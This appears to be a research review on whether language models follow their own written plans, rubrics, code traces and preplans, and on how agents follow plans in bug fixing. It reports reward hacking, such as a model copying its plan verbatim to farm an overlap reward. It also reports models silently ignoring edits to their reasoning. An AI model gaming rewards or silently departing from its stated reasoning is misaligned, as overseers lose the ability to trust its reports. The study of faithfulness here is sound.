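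The forcing test proposed above for sentence codes would also measure how much topic vectors control the text, but the result would probably depend on where in the document the vector is changed. Halfway through a story about a trial, the hidden state already contains much of the old topic, so switching the vector to weather would probably have less effect than at the start, when there is no earlier text.

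Altabaa and Lafferty provide the best evidence that a latent variable can be useful for control without improving prediction. They worked with two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on six kinds of synthetic problem, each solvable by three methods. For example, one can solve 3x + 6 = 21 by first subtracting 6 or first dividing by 3. A linear probe could read the method from the models' hidden states before the latent variable, z, was added, but standard variational training left z unused or unrelated to the method.

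They then changed the training objective to reward z for explaining the tokens that the original model found hardest to predict, which are often where one method diverges from another. To test the result, they reused the z from one problem on another of the same kind and checked whether both solutions used the same method. The methods matched much more often than with standard training, and the models still produced valid solutions. The effect weakened when they emphasized easily predicted tokens instead.

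The aim was to keep the model's overall distribution of answers unchanged, not to improve prediction. Reusing z is close to an edit test, but with three equally common methods, two unrelated solutions would use the same method a third of the time by chance. The same z could also stand for different methods in different kinds of problem. Altabaa and Lafferty leave open whether their approach works for reasoning without a short list of known methods.

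## Editing rubrics, queries and execution traces

In *Breaking the Chain* (Somov et al.), the model first writes a structure, such as a marking rubric, and a fixed rule gives the correct output for it. These structures are explicit plans, though not outlines for prose. If the grade is the number of ticked items in a rubric and an editor unticks one, the grade should fall by exactly one. Since every edit has one correct result, a program can check whether the model followed it. With an outline item such as "the hero trusts her mentor", someone has to judge whether an edit worked, because many different chapters could fit the item.

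The researchers tested 12 open models, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Structure the model writes first | Rule that gives the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry student's answer | Rubric with each item marked true or false | Count the true items |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the evidence | Combine the answers into a verdict |
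| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | Query in a small formal language | Run the query |
| CRUXEval | Work out what a Python function returns | Trace listing the variables' values at each line | Compute the return value from the traced values |

### One flipped entry

In one RiceChem question, students have to explain why each electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom than the one before, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. The rubric has eight items, including whether the student says that the fifth electron comes from a shell closer to the nucleus. Two items are alternatives, one for a correct and one for a partial explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy, so the highest possible grade is 7. For one good answer, Qwen-3 8B filled in the rubric exactly as in the reference, with seven items marked true, and gave a grade of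 7.

The researchers then changed only the item for a correct explanation, from true to false. They gave the model the same question and student's answer, placed the edited rubric in its reply as if the model had written it, and added the words "Final grade" so that the model only had to supply the number. It wrote 6, the number of items still marked true, so it followed the edit.

This kind of edit introduces an error into a correct structure. When the model's structure was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the reference version. In their example, Qwen-3 8B gave another student 6 points for an answer that deserved 2, then changed the grade to 2 when it received the correct rubric. The published copy of its first rubric shows only four true items, so the 6 apparently didn't follow from that rubric either.

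### Consistency before and after the edit

Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

self-consistency = share of examples in which output = rule(structure)

strong score = share of examples in which output = rule(structure) and new output = rule(edited structure)

Self-consistency measures agreement between the structure and the output, while the strong score also tests whether the output changes when the structure is edited. The gap between them is the share of examples in which the model was consistent before the edit but not after it. This gap averaged about 18 to 23 points on RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. It was smaller on TabFact, where some models had little consistency to lose. Qwen-3 8B's answers there matched its own queries only 28% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B's never did.

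| Dataset and model | Consistent before the edit (%) | Consistent after the edit (%) | Consistent both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, average of 12 models | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| RiceChem, Qwen-3 8B | 63 | 71 | 52 |
| AVeriTeC, average of 11 models | 72 | 58 | 49 |
| AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B | 72 | 41 | 31 |
| CRUXEval, Qwen-3 8B | 55 | 35 | 30 |
| CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B | 74 | 16 | 15 |

The AVeriTeC average leaves out Qwen3-235B. Its accuracy on that dataset was 40% with the ordinary prompt and fell to 4% and then 0% with more forceful ones. Guessing between two verdicts would give about 50%, so its answers were probably in the wrong format.

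The strong score is a harsh measure because the model has to be consistent both before and after the edit. Suppose a model always uses its rubric but miscounts at random a fifth of the time. It would be consistent in 80% of cases before the edit and 80% after, but it would be consistent both times in only 64%. The gap would be 16 points even though the model never ignored an edit.

Miscounting could explain much of the RiceChem gap. On average, models were consistent with 58% of the edited rubrics, not far below the 63% for their own, and Qwen-3 8B was more consistent with the edited ones. But miscounting can't explain why Qwen3-235B's consistency on code traces fell from 74% to 16%.

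### Why a capable model can bypass a trace

One CRUXEval example uses a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result:

y = x + 1

return y × 2

The model has to work out what the function returns when x is 3. It writes a trace in which y is 4, then answers 8. The researchers change y to 7 in the trace, so a model that follows the trace should now answer 14. However, the function and the value of x are still in the prompt, and a model that can work out two lines of code without writing anything down can get 8 from those alone.

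*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines perfect step-by-step reasoning as the extreme where the answer depends only on the written step, and perfect skip-step reasoning as the opposite extreme, where it depends only on the input. Both give the same answer whenever the written step is correct, so self-consistency can't distinguish them.

The direct route only helps a model that can do the task without the trace. Qwen3-235B gave the right return value for 71% of the original functions and followed 16% of the altered traces. Falcon-3 3B gave the right value for 31% of the functions but followed 41% of the altered traces. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B followed 47%, more than much smaller Qwen models. Llama was right on 48% of the original functions, less often than Qwen3-235B, so the ability to simulate code may matter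 more than the number of parameters.

On TabFact, Qwen-3 8B sometimes bypassed its own query even when the query had not been edited. It was right 46% of the time, but only 28% of its answers matched the query's result, so at least 18% of its answers were right without following from the query.

### Letting a program apply the rule

Somov and colleagues also had eight models hand the structure to an external program. After filling in a rubric, for example, the model copies its true and false entries into a call to a scoring program, whose result counts as the model's grade. This cut the gap to below 3 points for most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where the gap was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B. The researchers conclude that the original gap was "largely computational", meaning the models had trouble applying the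 rule to the edited structure.

This result is useful to anyone building a grading system. If edits to the rubric must change the grade, a program should add up the marks. But the result is weak evidence about how the model makes its own decisions, because the model only has to copy the list just above it, and the program then guarantees that the grade follows. Copying can look like reliance in other tests too. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that small models given edited solutions to maths problems largely repeated whatever answer appeared at the end.

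The tool experiment also can't show whether the model has trouble applying the rule or bypasses the rubric, because the gap disappears in both cases. If the model has trouble counting true items, the program counts them for it. If the model would have ignored the rubric and graded the student's answer directly, the tool call prevents this.

Somov and colleagues use both explanations. For the code traces, they conclude that the tool blocked a shortcut and that the failure was "active bypass rather than computational inability". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the gap is largely computational overall, but both can be true if they apply to different datasets. On RiceChem, models were about as inconsistent with their own rubrics as with edited ones, which suggests trouble with counting. On CRUXEval, the best model handled its own traces well but edited ones badly, which suggests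 bypassing.

The AVeriTeC results are less clear. The researchers think models tend to stick to a verdict whatever the checklist implies. But the task instructions don't include a rule for combining the answers into a verdict, so models may also have had to guess it from a few worked examples.

Two checks would help separate the explanations. The first is to give the model only the edited structure, without the student's answer or the function. If it then produces the right output, it can apply the rule, and its failures with the full prompt are probably due to the direct route. The second is to examine the wrong outputs. If an edit should lower a grade from 7 to 6, a model that still writes 7 may be ignoring the edit, while one that writes 5 has more likely miscounted.

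Using the tool also made models less accurate on three of the four datasets. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval and from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, and it hardly changed on RiceChem. The tool runs a faulty query exactly as written. Without it, models could bypass their own queries and traces, and they seem to have avoided some errors that way.

### Stronger instructions and preference training

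The default prompt didn't mention that anyone might change the structure. In one variation, Somov and colleagues warned the model that this could happen and told it to prioritize the structure over the original input. In another, they called the structure "the ultimate truth" and told the model that its score depended only on compliance.

These instructions made little difference. The average strong score on RiceChem rose only from 46% to 48% with the most forceful version. Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC.

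But some of the larger models responded much more. On AVeriTeC, the same instructions raised Qwen-3 14B's strong score from 46% to 65%, Qwen-3 32B's from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 59% to 75%. These models may already have been able to follow the edited checklist but needed to be told that it took precedence. On code traces, however, Qwen3-235B went from 15% to 14%, so unclear instructions can't have been its main problem there. Small differences should be treated with caution, because the commentary reports that Falcon-3 7B improved from 46% to 62% on AVeriTeC, while the table shows a fall from 76% to 70%.

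Training had a larger but uneven effect. The researchers used direct preference optimization to fine-tune two models on pairs of answers to prompts with edited structures. This method makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred answer followed the edit and the other kept to the original output. Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 29% on AVeriTeC. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points on CRUXEval and no more than three on any other dataset.

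The AVeriTeC result is odd because Qwen-3 8B improved there in almost every other way. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%. The share of initially consistent examples in which it also followed the edit therefore fell from 43% to 31%. Part of the accuracy gain may be a recovery, since the model had scored 83% when it gave a verdict without writing a checklist.

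On TabFact, training raised the model's accuracy to 79%, but only 33% of its answers matched its own queries. At least 46% of its answers were correct without following from the query, compared with at least 18% before training. A model can thus become much better at a task while a smaller share of its correct answers follows from the structure it writes.

### Is it a failure to ignore a false edit?

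In the code example, the edited trace is false because x + 1 isn't 7 when x is 3. The function returns 8 regardless of the trace, so a model that answers 8 has departed from its plan but answered correctly. The same is true of a model that gives the student a 7 in the chemistry example, because the student did explain the relationship.

The model also cannot distinguish a deliberate edit from its own mistake, because the edited rubric appears in its own reply and the ordinary prompt instructs it to mark each item strictly on the basis of the student's answer. Using a structure can also make a model less accurate, even when nobody edits the structure. For the 11 models with both figures, writing a checklist before the verdict lowered average accuracy on AVeriTeC from 82% to 61%.

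Research on tools, by contrast, counts adopting altered text as a fault. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results that 14 models received from web searches, other models and code. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each kind of tool, and 68.0% of those from web searches, which the study treats as overreliance. A model that adopted every false statement it was given would do badly on this test, even though it would do very well on tests of whether models follow edits.

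On RiceChem, however, there is a good case for following the edited rubric, because the instructions define the grade as the number of true items. A grader who disagrees with the rubric should still write 6. A teacher who deliberately lowers a mark needs the total to change, even if the model would have given a higher grade. The code task instead asks what the function returns, so 14 would be wrong.

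Somov and colleagues found that models followed corrections less often than introduced errors. If models ignored edits out of good judgement, they should follow corrections more often, so good judgement can't be the general explanation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because corrections only occur on examples that the model got wrong the first time, which are probably harder, and a correction can change several entries at once. Still, a model that misread the student's answer once can misread it again, and the corrected rubric will then conflict with its reading. The model can therefore ignore a correction for the same reason that it ignores a false edit.

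The worst outcome for the person who made the edit is that the model silently keeps the old result. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) similarly counts a recovery from an error planted in a model's reasoning as faithful only if the model's output mentions the error. The models in *Breaking the Chain* couldn't flag a problem with an edit because they were allowed to write only the final output. A fairer test would let them write objections and count these separately from cases in which they ignored the edit without comment.

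### Edits that the input leaves open

Another way to avoid the problem is to edit only details that the input doesn't specify. Xu and colleagues did this in their study of image generators. In one scene, the user's prompt is "A photo of a kitchen windowsill", and the plan adds a green watering can, exactly two potted plants, a jar to the left of the can and no cat. The researchers changed one of these details at a time, in 20 scenes with three images each. Nothing in the prompt contradicts a pink watering can, so ignoring that edit can't be explained as good judgement. They also moved the details from the plan to the prompt, to test whether the generator could draw them at all. BAGEL produced the right number of objects in 18% of images when neither text gave a number, 35% when the plan did and 43% when the prompt did. Most of its counting errors therefore come from the generator and would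 remain without a plan.

T2I-R1's sensitivity to paraphrase affects counts as well as colours. When the researchers changed the number in the plan from two to five, the generator produced five objects 12 percentage points more often, but merely rewording the original plan made it produce the correct two objects 25 points less often. To subtract this sensitivity, one can compare the edited plan with a paraphrase:

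corrected edit response = p(new value | edited plan) − p(new value | paraphrased plan)

For colour, T2I-R1's uncorrected edit response was 75 points. Rewording seems unlikely to explain this, because it would often have to produce the colour named in the edit by chance. With 60 images per condition, though, a 12-point difference would be uncertain even without the rewording problem.

The correction can remove an apparent effect altogether. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They recommend using paraphrases that change about as many tokens as the edit does, because larger changes probably disturb the output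 more. Their method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to a factor, not whether it should be, so it wouldn't settle the dispute over false rubrics.

A paraphrase control would matter more for AVeriTeC than for RiceChem, two of the datasets Somov and colleagues use. AVeriTeC has only two verdicts, so when an edit implies the opposite verdict, any disturbance that changes the model's answer looks like following the edit. On RiceChem, a random disturbance would seldom change a 7 to exactly the grade the edit implies. A suitable control would reword one of the checklist's questions without changing its answer, and count how often the verdict changes anyway.

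## Training a model to use its plan in mathematics

Somov and colleagues trained models on edited rubrics and checklists, with uneven results. For mathematics, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, instead rewarded a model during training whenever its plan followed from an analysis it had written earlier, as assessed by a judge model.

Their models write three things in order: an analysis called the preplan, a plan and a solution. The preplan is a paragraph that describes the type of problem, names useful concepts and warns of likely mistakes, but is not supposed to calculate anything. The plan lists the steps and the solution carries them out. One of their examples asks how many whole-number solutions, within certain limits, this equation has:

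12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The model wrote in its preplan that the equation's form suggests factoring and that each factor gives a family of solutions. It then factored the equation and got the correct count, 117. A model without a preplan used a clumsier method and found only 84.

### Why imitation may teach only the form

Training starts with imitation of examples written by other models. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those being trained, wrote preplans and then plans based on them, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions from the plans. Wang and Zhang kept the examples with a correct answer and little or no calculation in the preplan, then fine-tuned four smaller models to reproduce them token by token.

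A model trained this way learns to write text that looks like a preplan, but it may not learn to use the preplan, because the question is still in its context when it writes the plan. If the question alone is enough to predict both the preplan's advice to factor and the plan to factor, imitation does not require the model to use the preplan.

Imitation does train a model to use the preplan when the preplan settles something that the question leaves open, such as which of two equally common methods to use. Liu and colleagues showed with science summaries that a model can respond strongly to its plan when the plans and texts in its training data match closely. Wang and Zhang's worry is reasonable, but they didn't test whether their models ignored the preplan after imitation alone.

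### The four-part reward

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is

reward = correctness + 0.1 × alignment + 0.3 × format − 0.1 × spoiler penalty

Correctness is 1 for a right answer. For a wrong one, a judge model awards up to 0.5 depending on how close the method came to working. Alignment is a judge's rating of how well the plan follows the preplan's strategy, rescaled from 0 to 1. Under the judge's instructions, a good plan that ignores the preplan should score low. Format is 1 if all three parts appear once, in order, with the final answer inside the solution.

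The spoiler penalty discourages the model from solving the problem in the preplan. If the preplan for the equation above already stated that the left side is (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) and worked out x from each factor, a plan to factor and solve for x would agree with it perfectly, but only because the model had already written the solution. A program checks the preplan for six signs of calculation, including phrases such as "simplifies to", three or more equals signs, and numbers with at least three digits. The first two signs carry no penalty, and each further one adds a penalty of 0.1. These are surface features, so a derivation written in ordinary words could still avoid the penalty.

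Alignment adds at most 0.1, which looks negligible next to 1 for a correct answer. But the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and rescales their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If all eight attempts are correct, well formed and free of spoilers, they differ only in alignment, and the division cancels the factor of 0.1. Alignment can therefore determine which attempts training reinforces on problems the model always gets right.

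No part of the reward checks whether the solution follows the plan. The judge compares only the plan with the preplan.

### What the ablation shows

Wang and Zhang also trained versions without some parts of the reward, but kept the format term in all of them. They tested every version on five sets of maths problems, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts. The table shows the average score across the five sets.

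| Model | Correctness and format | Spoiler penalty added | Alignment added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.7 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

The spoiler penalty added 1.5 points on average and alignment 1.2. The contribution of the format term is unknown because every version had it.

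The last column is puzzling because, as the paper describes it, the version with alignment added already has all four parts and should be the same as the full method. Yet the full method scores 1.1 points higher on average, almost as much as alignment seems to contribute. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since the full method is ahead on 39 of the 40 separate scores (some of which count problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) and ties on the other. The training may have differed in some unreported way, and the gain from alignment is hard to interpret until someone identifies the difference. In any case, better answers wouldn't show that the plans had come to depend on the preplans.

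### Replacing the preplan

To test this dependence more directly, Wang and Zhang replaced the fully trained models' preplans and let the models write the plan and solution from there. They used the 500 problems in MATH-500 and again took the majority answer from 16 attempts. The last column shows the models' results before this training.

| Model | Own preplan | Own preplan, sentences shuffled | Generic preplan | Preplan from another problem | Before training |
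|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.2 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 46.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 27.8 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88.6 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 36.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 37.0 | 55.2 |

Wang and Zhang conclude that the models genuinely use their preplans. That could mean that the preplan influences the answer, that the model needs the preplan, or that the model follows it.

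Giving Qwen3-4B a preplan from another problem halved its score, which couldn't have happened if the preplan had no influence on its answers. A generic preplan, used as a control, caused a much smaller loss, so most of the damage came from the content of the mismatched preplans.

The models' own preplans may account for much of the little they gained from training. With the same placebo, a generic preplan that contained nothing about the problem, Qwen3-4B lost only three points, but that was more than it had gained from training. All three Qwen models scored slightly below their original versions when given generic preplans. Some of the drop could also come from the placeholder being unfamiliar.

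The shuffled preplans were meant to show that the models rely on the preplan's information and not on its order. Qwen3-4B's result fits this, since shuffling lowered its score by less than a point. But Llama lost eight points when the sentences of its own preplan were shuffled, slightly more than when it had no information. Either Llama depends on the order, or any odd-looking preplan lowers its score.

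Whether the models do what a preplan recommends is still unknown. Given a geometry problem and a preplan about remainders, a model might try to use remainders on the problem, solve an imaginary problem about remainders, or produce confused reasoning. All three would probably end in a wrong answer, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Even with a preplan from another problem, Qwen3-4B found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 79.2% of the problems, though the right answer was the majority answer on only 46.8%.

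The collapse also doesn't show that the alignment reward worked, because models without such a reward can be just as easy to mislead. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted reasoning about a different question at the start of a model's reasoning, and accuracy dropped sharply. They inspected 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model that had received only the first tenth of an inserted passage. In 28 of them, the model continued the inserted line of reasoning. This suggests that models follow inserted material rather than just getting confused by it, but they are probably more likely to continue an unfinished passage than to follow a complete preplan.

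Attributing the result to the reward would require running the replacement test on a model trained without the alignment term. Wang and Zhang had such models from their ablation but report the test only for the full method.

### Swapping one valid method for another

A finer test would change the preplan's recommendation without making it wrong. The equation above can be solved by factoring or by applying the quadratic formula with x as the unknown. Both give x = 3y/4 and x = −2y/3. The experimenter would write two preplans that differ only in which method they recommend, and a judge that hasn't seen the preplan would label the method in each solution. The edit response is then

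p(solution uses formula | preplan recommends formula) − p(solution uses formula | preplan recommends factoring)

Suppose one model uses the formula in 80% of solutions when the preplan recommends it and in 10% when the preplan recommends factoring, so its response to the preplan is 70 percentage points. A model that nearly always factors would have a response close to zero. Both might answer 85% of the problems correctly under either preplan, so their accuracy wouldn't distinguish them.

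The model must be able to carry out both methods, or it could fail to follow the preplan because it lacks the skill. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gave two small models one strategy at a time as guidance and found that how often solutions use a strategy poorly predicts whether a model can carry it out. It would therefore make sense to first put each method in the question and keep only the problems that the model can solve both ways.

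The judge should also label the method in the plan. A model might plan to use the formula and then factor instead, a failure at the step the reward doesn't cover.

### Reliance or resemblance

The alignment judge's instructions give the top score to a plan that "would be DIFFERENT if the preplan suggested a different approach". This is the right criterion, but the judge gets only one preplan and one plan, so its score is a guess about whether the plan would change, based on how well the two match.

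A model can improve the match between its preplan and its plan by relying more on the preplan, or by writing preplans that better predict the plan it would have written anyway. If it always factors a certain kind of equation, for example, a preplan that recommends factoring will earn a high alignment score even if it doesn't influence the plan. The spoiler penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies to calculations, not to naming a method. Rewarding judged alignment may well produce some reliance on the preplan, but a high reward doesn't show that it has.

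The model in *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a question into sub-questions before searching for documents. Part of its reward depended on how many words its reasoning at each step shared with the matching sub-question. After about 90 training steps, the model was copying the plan word for word into its reasoning, and its training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1.

They fixed this by giving the full reward for any average overlap (F1) above 0.25, so further copying didn't increase it. Training then stayed stable, but the threshold is easy to reach. Repeating an eight-word sub-question in a 50-word passage gives an F1 of 2 × 8 / (8 + 50) = 0.28, whatever the other 42 words are. Removing the plan reward lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points on questions that need several searches. This shows that the reward helped the model find answers, but not that changing a sub-question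 would change what the model searches for.

When the plan comes from outside, the model can't earn reward by adapting the plan to what it already tends to write. In its first stage, *PilotRL* (2025) trains an agent on plans from a stronger model and rewards it for output that matches the current step. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) similarly freezes the planner while training the part that writes the report. It rewards that part for covering each branch's key points and for reusing the branches' words in the final answer. Some of the output could still match the plan only because the model would have written it without one.

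### Rewarding plans that help

*Plan Then Action* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PTA-GRPO, which is sometimes grouped with these methods but doesn't reward the model for following its plan. For each maths problem, the model writes four plans and three solutions from each, and a plan gets a higher reward when more of its solutions are correct. Without this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four sets of problems fell from 58.5 to 54.6, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

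If the plans had no effect on the solutions, all four plans for a problem would have the same chance of success, and their scores would differ only by luck. With three solutions per plan and a 50% chance that each is correct, two such plans would get different scores 69% of the time. The gain in accuracy is therefore indirect evidence that the content of the plans matters. But a plan can help without the solution following it step by step, and Dou and colleagues assume, without checking, that rewarding correct answers encourages the model to follow its plan.

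Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measure more directly whether a plan helps. They train a planner whose written reasoning goes to a second model, the executor, which never changes. The planner's reward is

0.5 × success + 0.5 × judged quality × (success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it)

On programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, this reward led to a score of 54.9, compared with 52.3 for rewarding success alone and 51.6 for rewarding judged quality without multiplying it by the measured benefit. Rewarding the judge's approval alone therefore didn't help here, although the differences are small. The part in brackets measures how much the model needs the reasoning to succeed, not whether it follows that reasoning specifically, so reasoning that gave away the whole answer would score very well on it. Han and colleagues try to prevent this by counting leaked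 code as a fault that lowers the quality score.

To reward specific following, training would need to include edited preplans, as the preference training by Somov and colleagues did for rubrics and checklists. The alignment judge could compare two plans for the same problem, one written from preplan A and one from preplan B:

reward = alignment of plan B with preplan B − alignment of plan A with preplan B

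A model that writes the same plan either way would get no reward. Some methods for training faithful reasoning also reward a model when its answer depends on its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), for example, rewards a model when deleting a reasoning step changes the answer.

However, a model trained to follow its preplan more closely could be even easier to mislead with a wrong one. Qwen3-4B already fails on half the problems when its preplan comes from a different problem. Training would also have to reward the model for rejecting a preplan that doesn't fit the question.

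## Plans given to software agents

An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands in the model's text and sends back the results. When fixing a bug, for example, the model might write a command to open a file, read what the program returns, then write an edit and a command to run a test. If its instructions include a plan, each action depends on four things:

p(next action | task, plan, earlier actions, their results)

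An agent's plan is written before the results of its commands are known. The plan may contradict nothing at the start and still turn out to be wrong after a few commands, so the agent can be right to abandon it. In the tests with edited rubrics and traces, a model could also be right to ignore an edit, but the reason was that the edit contradicted the prompt.

### Scoring a bug fix against its plan

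*From Plan to Action* tested how well coding agents follow a standard plan with four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patching: edit the code.
4. Validation: run tests to check the fix.

The researchers gave eight versions of the instructions to four models from 2024 and 2025, all running in a program called SWE-agent, and analysed 21,120 runs. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. Software assigned each action to a phase and calculated three scores:

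coverage = planned phases that appear / phases in the plan

order = largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order / phases in the plan

fidelity = phases in the plan / (phases in the plan + kinds of unplanned phase that appear)

Compliance is the cube root of their product. One agent wrote its reproduction test before reading the code, then carried out the other phases in order. Three of its four phases are in sequence, so its order is 3/4 and its compliance is 0.91. Another agent read the code, patched it and stopped, so its coverage and order are both 1/2 and its compliance is 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers both an agent's coverage and its order, whereas the order score proposed above for stories covers only the items that appear.

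The table shows the results with the standard plan. In cells with two values, the first is for issues the agent fixed and the second is for issues it didn't.

| Model | Issues fixed (%) | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
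| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

GPT-5 mini's coverage and order scores are equal, so the phases it carried out were in the planned order. It lost points by skipping phases, usually reproduction. Devstral-small skipped almost no phases but typically added one kind of phase, running the repository's existing tests.

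Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more on the issues they fixed, but the other two models showed no clear relationship between compliance and success. The researchers attribute GPT-5 mini's result to it skipping reproduction on easy issues and following the plan more closely on hard ones. That fits the hard issues it fixed, where coverage was 0.85, but coverage was only 0.62 on the hard issues it failed to fix.

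### Habits that look like compliance

With the plan removed from the instructions, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order in most runs. GPT-5 mini also followed part of the sequence, but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly just read the code and patched it. When models follow the phases without the plan, it is probably because they learned much the same debugging routine in training.

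An agent that habitually goes through all four phases and also runs the existing tests would score 0.93 for compliance without ever seeing the plan. Such habits inflate agreement, just as it is inflated when two stages independently learn to put the methods section first. Devstral-small's average with the plan was no higher than 0.93, so habit alone could account for it. Even an agent that only reads and patches, which is about the minimum needed to fix a bug, scores 0.63. DeepSeek-V3 mostly behaved like that agent without the plan, but scored about 0.82 with it. The plan therefore seems to have influenced DeepSeek-V3 more than Devstral-small, although Devstral-small had the higher score.

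The models may also have learned the routine from solutions to these same issues. On 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro, which models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. But these issues are also harder, and the agents often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

Changing the order of the steps in a plan is a better test of whether agents follow it. One version put patching the code before writing the reproduction test. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and its order score on fixed issues was 0.75, exactly the score the old order gets under the new plan. Yet its compliance fell only from 0.92 to 0.84, so an agent can score high on compliance without following the one change to the plan. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, as the new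 plan specified, but it had also done so with no plan.

Devstral-small did respond when the plan gained a fifth phase, a summary of the changes before submission. Its coverage on fixed issues stayed at 0.99. A run without the summary could score at most 0.80, for four phases out of five, so nearly all of those runs must have included one. The model is unlikely to have added the summaries without being told to, because the main extra phase in its standard runs was running existing tests.

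The researchers also tried adding steps to run existing tests at the start and end of the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran such tests, and their success rates hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer issues, apparently because the long test output early in the run led it to start setting up the test environment instead.

### Can a poor plan be worse than none?

All four models fixed fewer issues without the standard plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because they already knew the routine, but large for DeepSeek-R1. Each model also fixed some issues without the plan that it had failed to fix with it. There were 96 of these in total, though random variation between runs could explain all but 31. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy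 that test.

The researchers conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. The best evidence comes from plans that left out the bug reproduction phase. With these plans, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and their success rates fell notably. The models seem to have treated the omission of the phase partly as an instruction to skip it. The drop in reproduction is also good evidence that the plan influenced them, since habit alone would have produced the same behaviour in both conditions.

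GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, but DeepSeek-V3 did only a little worse, probably because it tended to skip that phase anyway. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in the wrong format until the program stopped it. But the same thing happened in 413 runs when the plan only added a summary at the end, which shouldn't make it a worse plan for fixing a bug. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been sensitive to any change in its instructions, so its failures are weak evidence of the plan's quality.

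### Plans that agents write for themselves

The standard plan is so general that an agent can follow it by accident, whereas a plan the agent writes for one task is more specific. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested such task-specific plans with newer models. It counted a plan as followed only if every step appeared in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 25% of its plans, Qwen3.6-35B 24% and Gemma-4-26B 12%.

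The study reports that agents deviate more from longer plans, but an all-or-nothing score falls with plan length even if agents follow each step equally well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully followed 26% of plans with four or five steps, as expected if it followed each step 74% of the time. At that rate, it would fully follow about 14% of plans with six or seven steps, and it followed 16%. The same calculation also comes close to the other two models' results on these coding tasks.

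Longer plans do seem harder to follow, however, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where agents do household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. Gemma-4-26B followed 50% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, when the same calculation predicts 36%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the program's labels agreed only weakly with those of two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, so it isn't always clear whether an agent has carried out a step.

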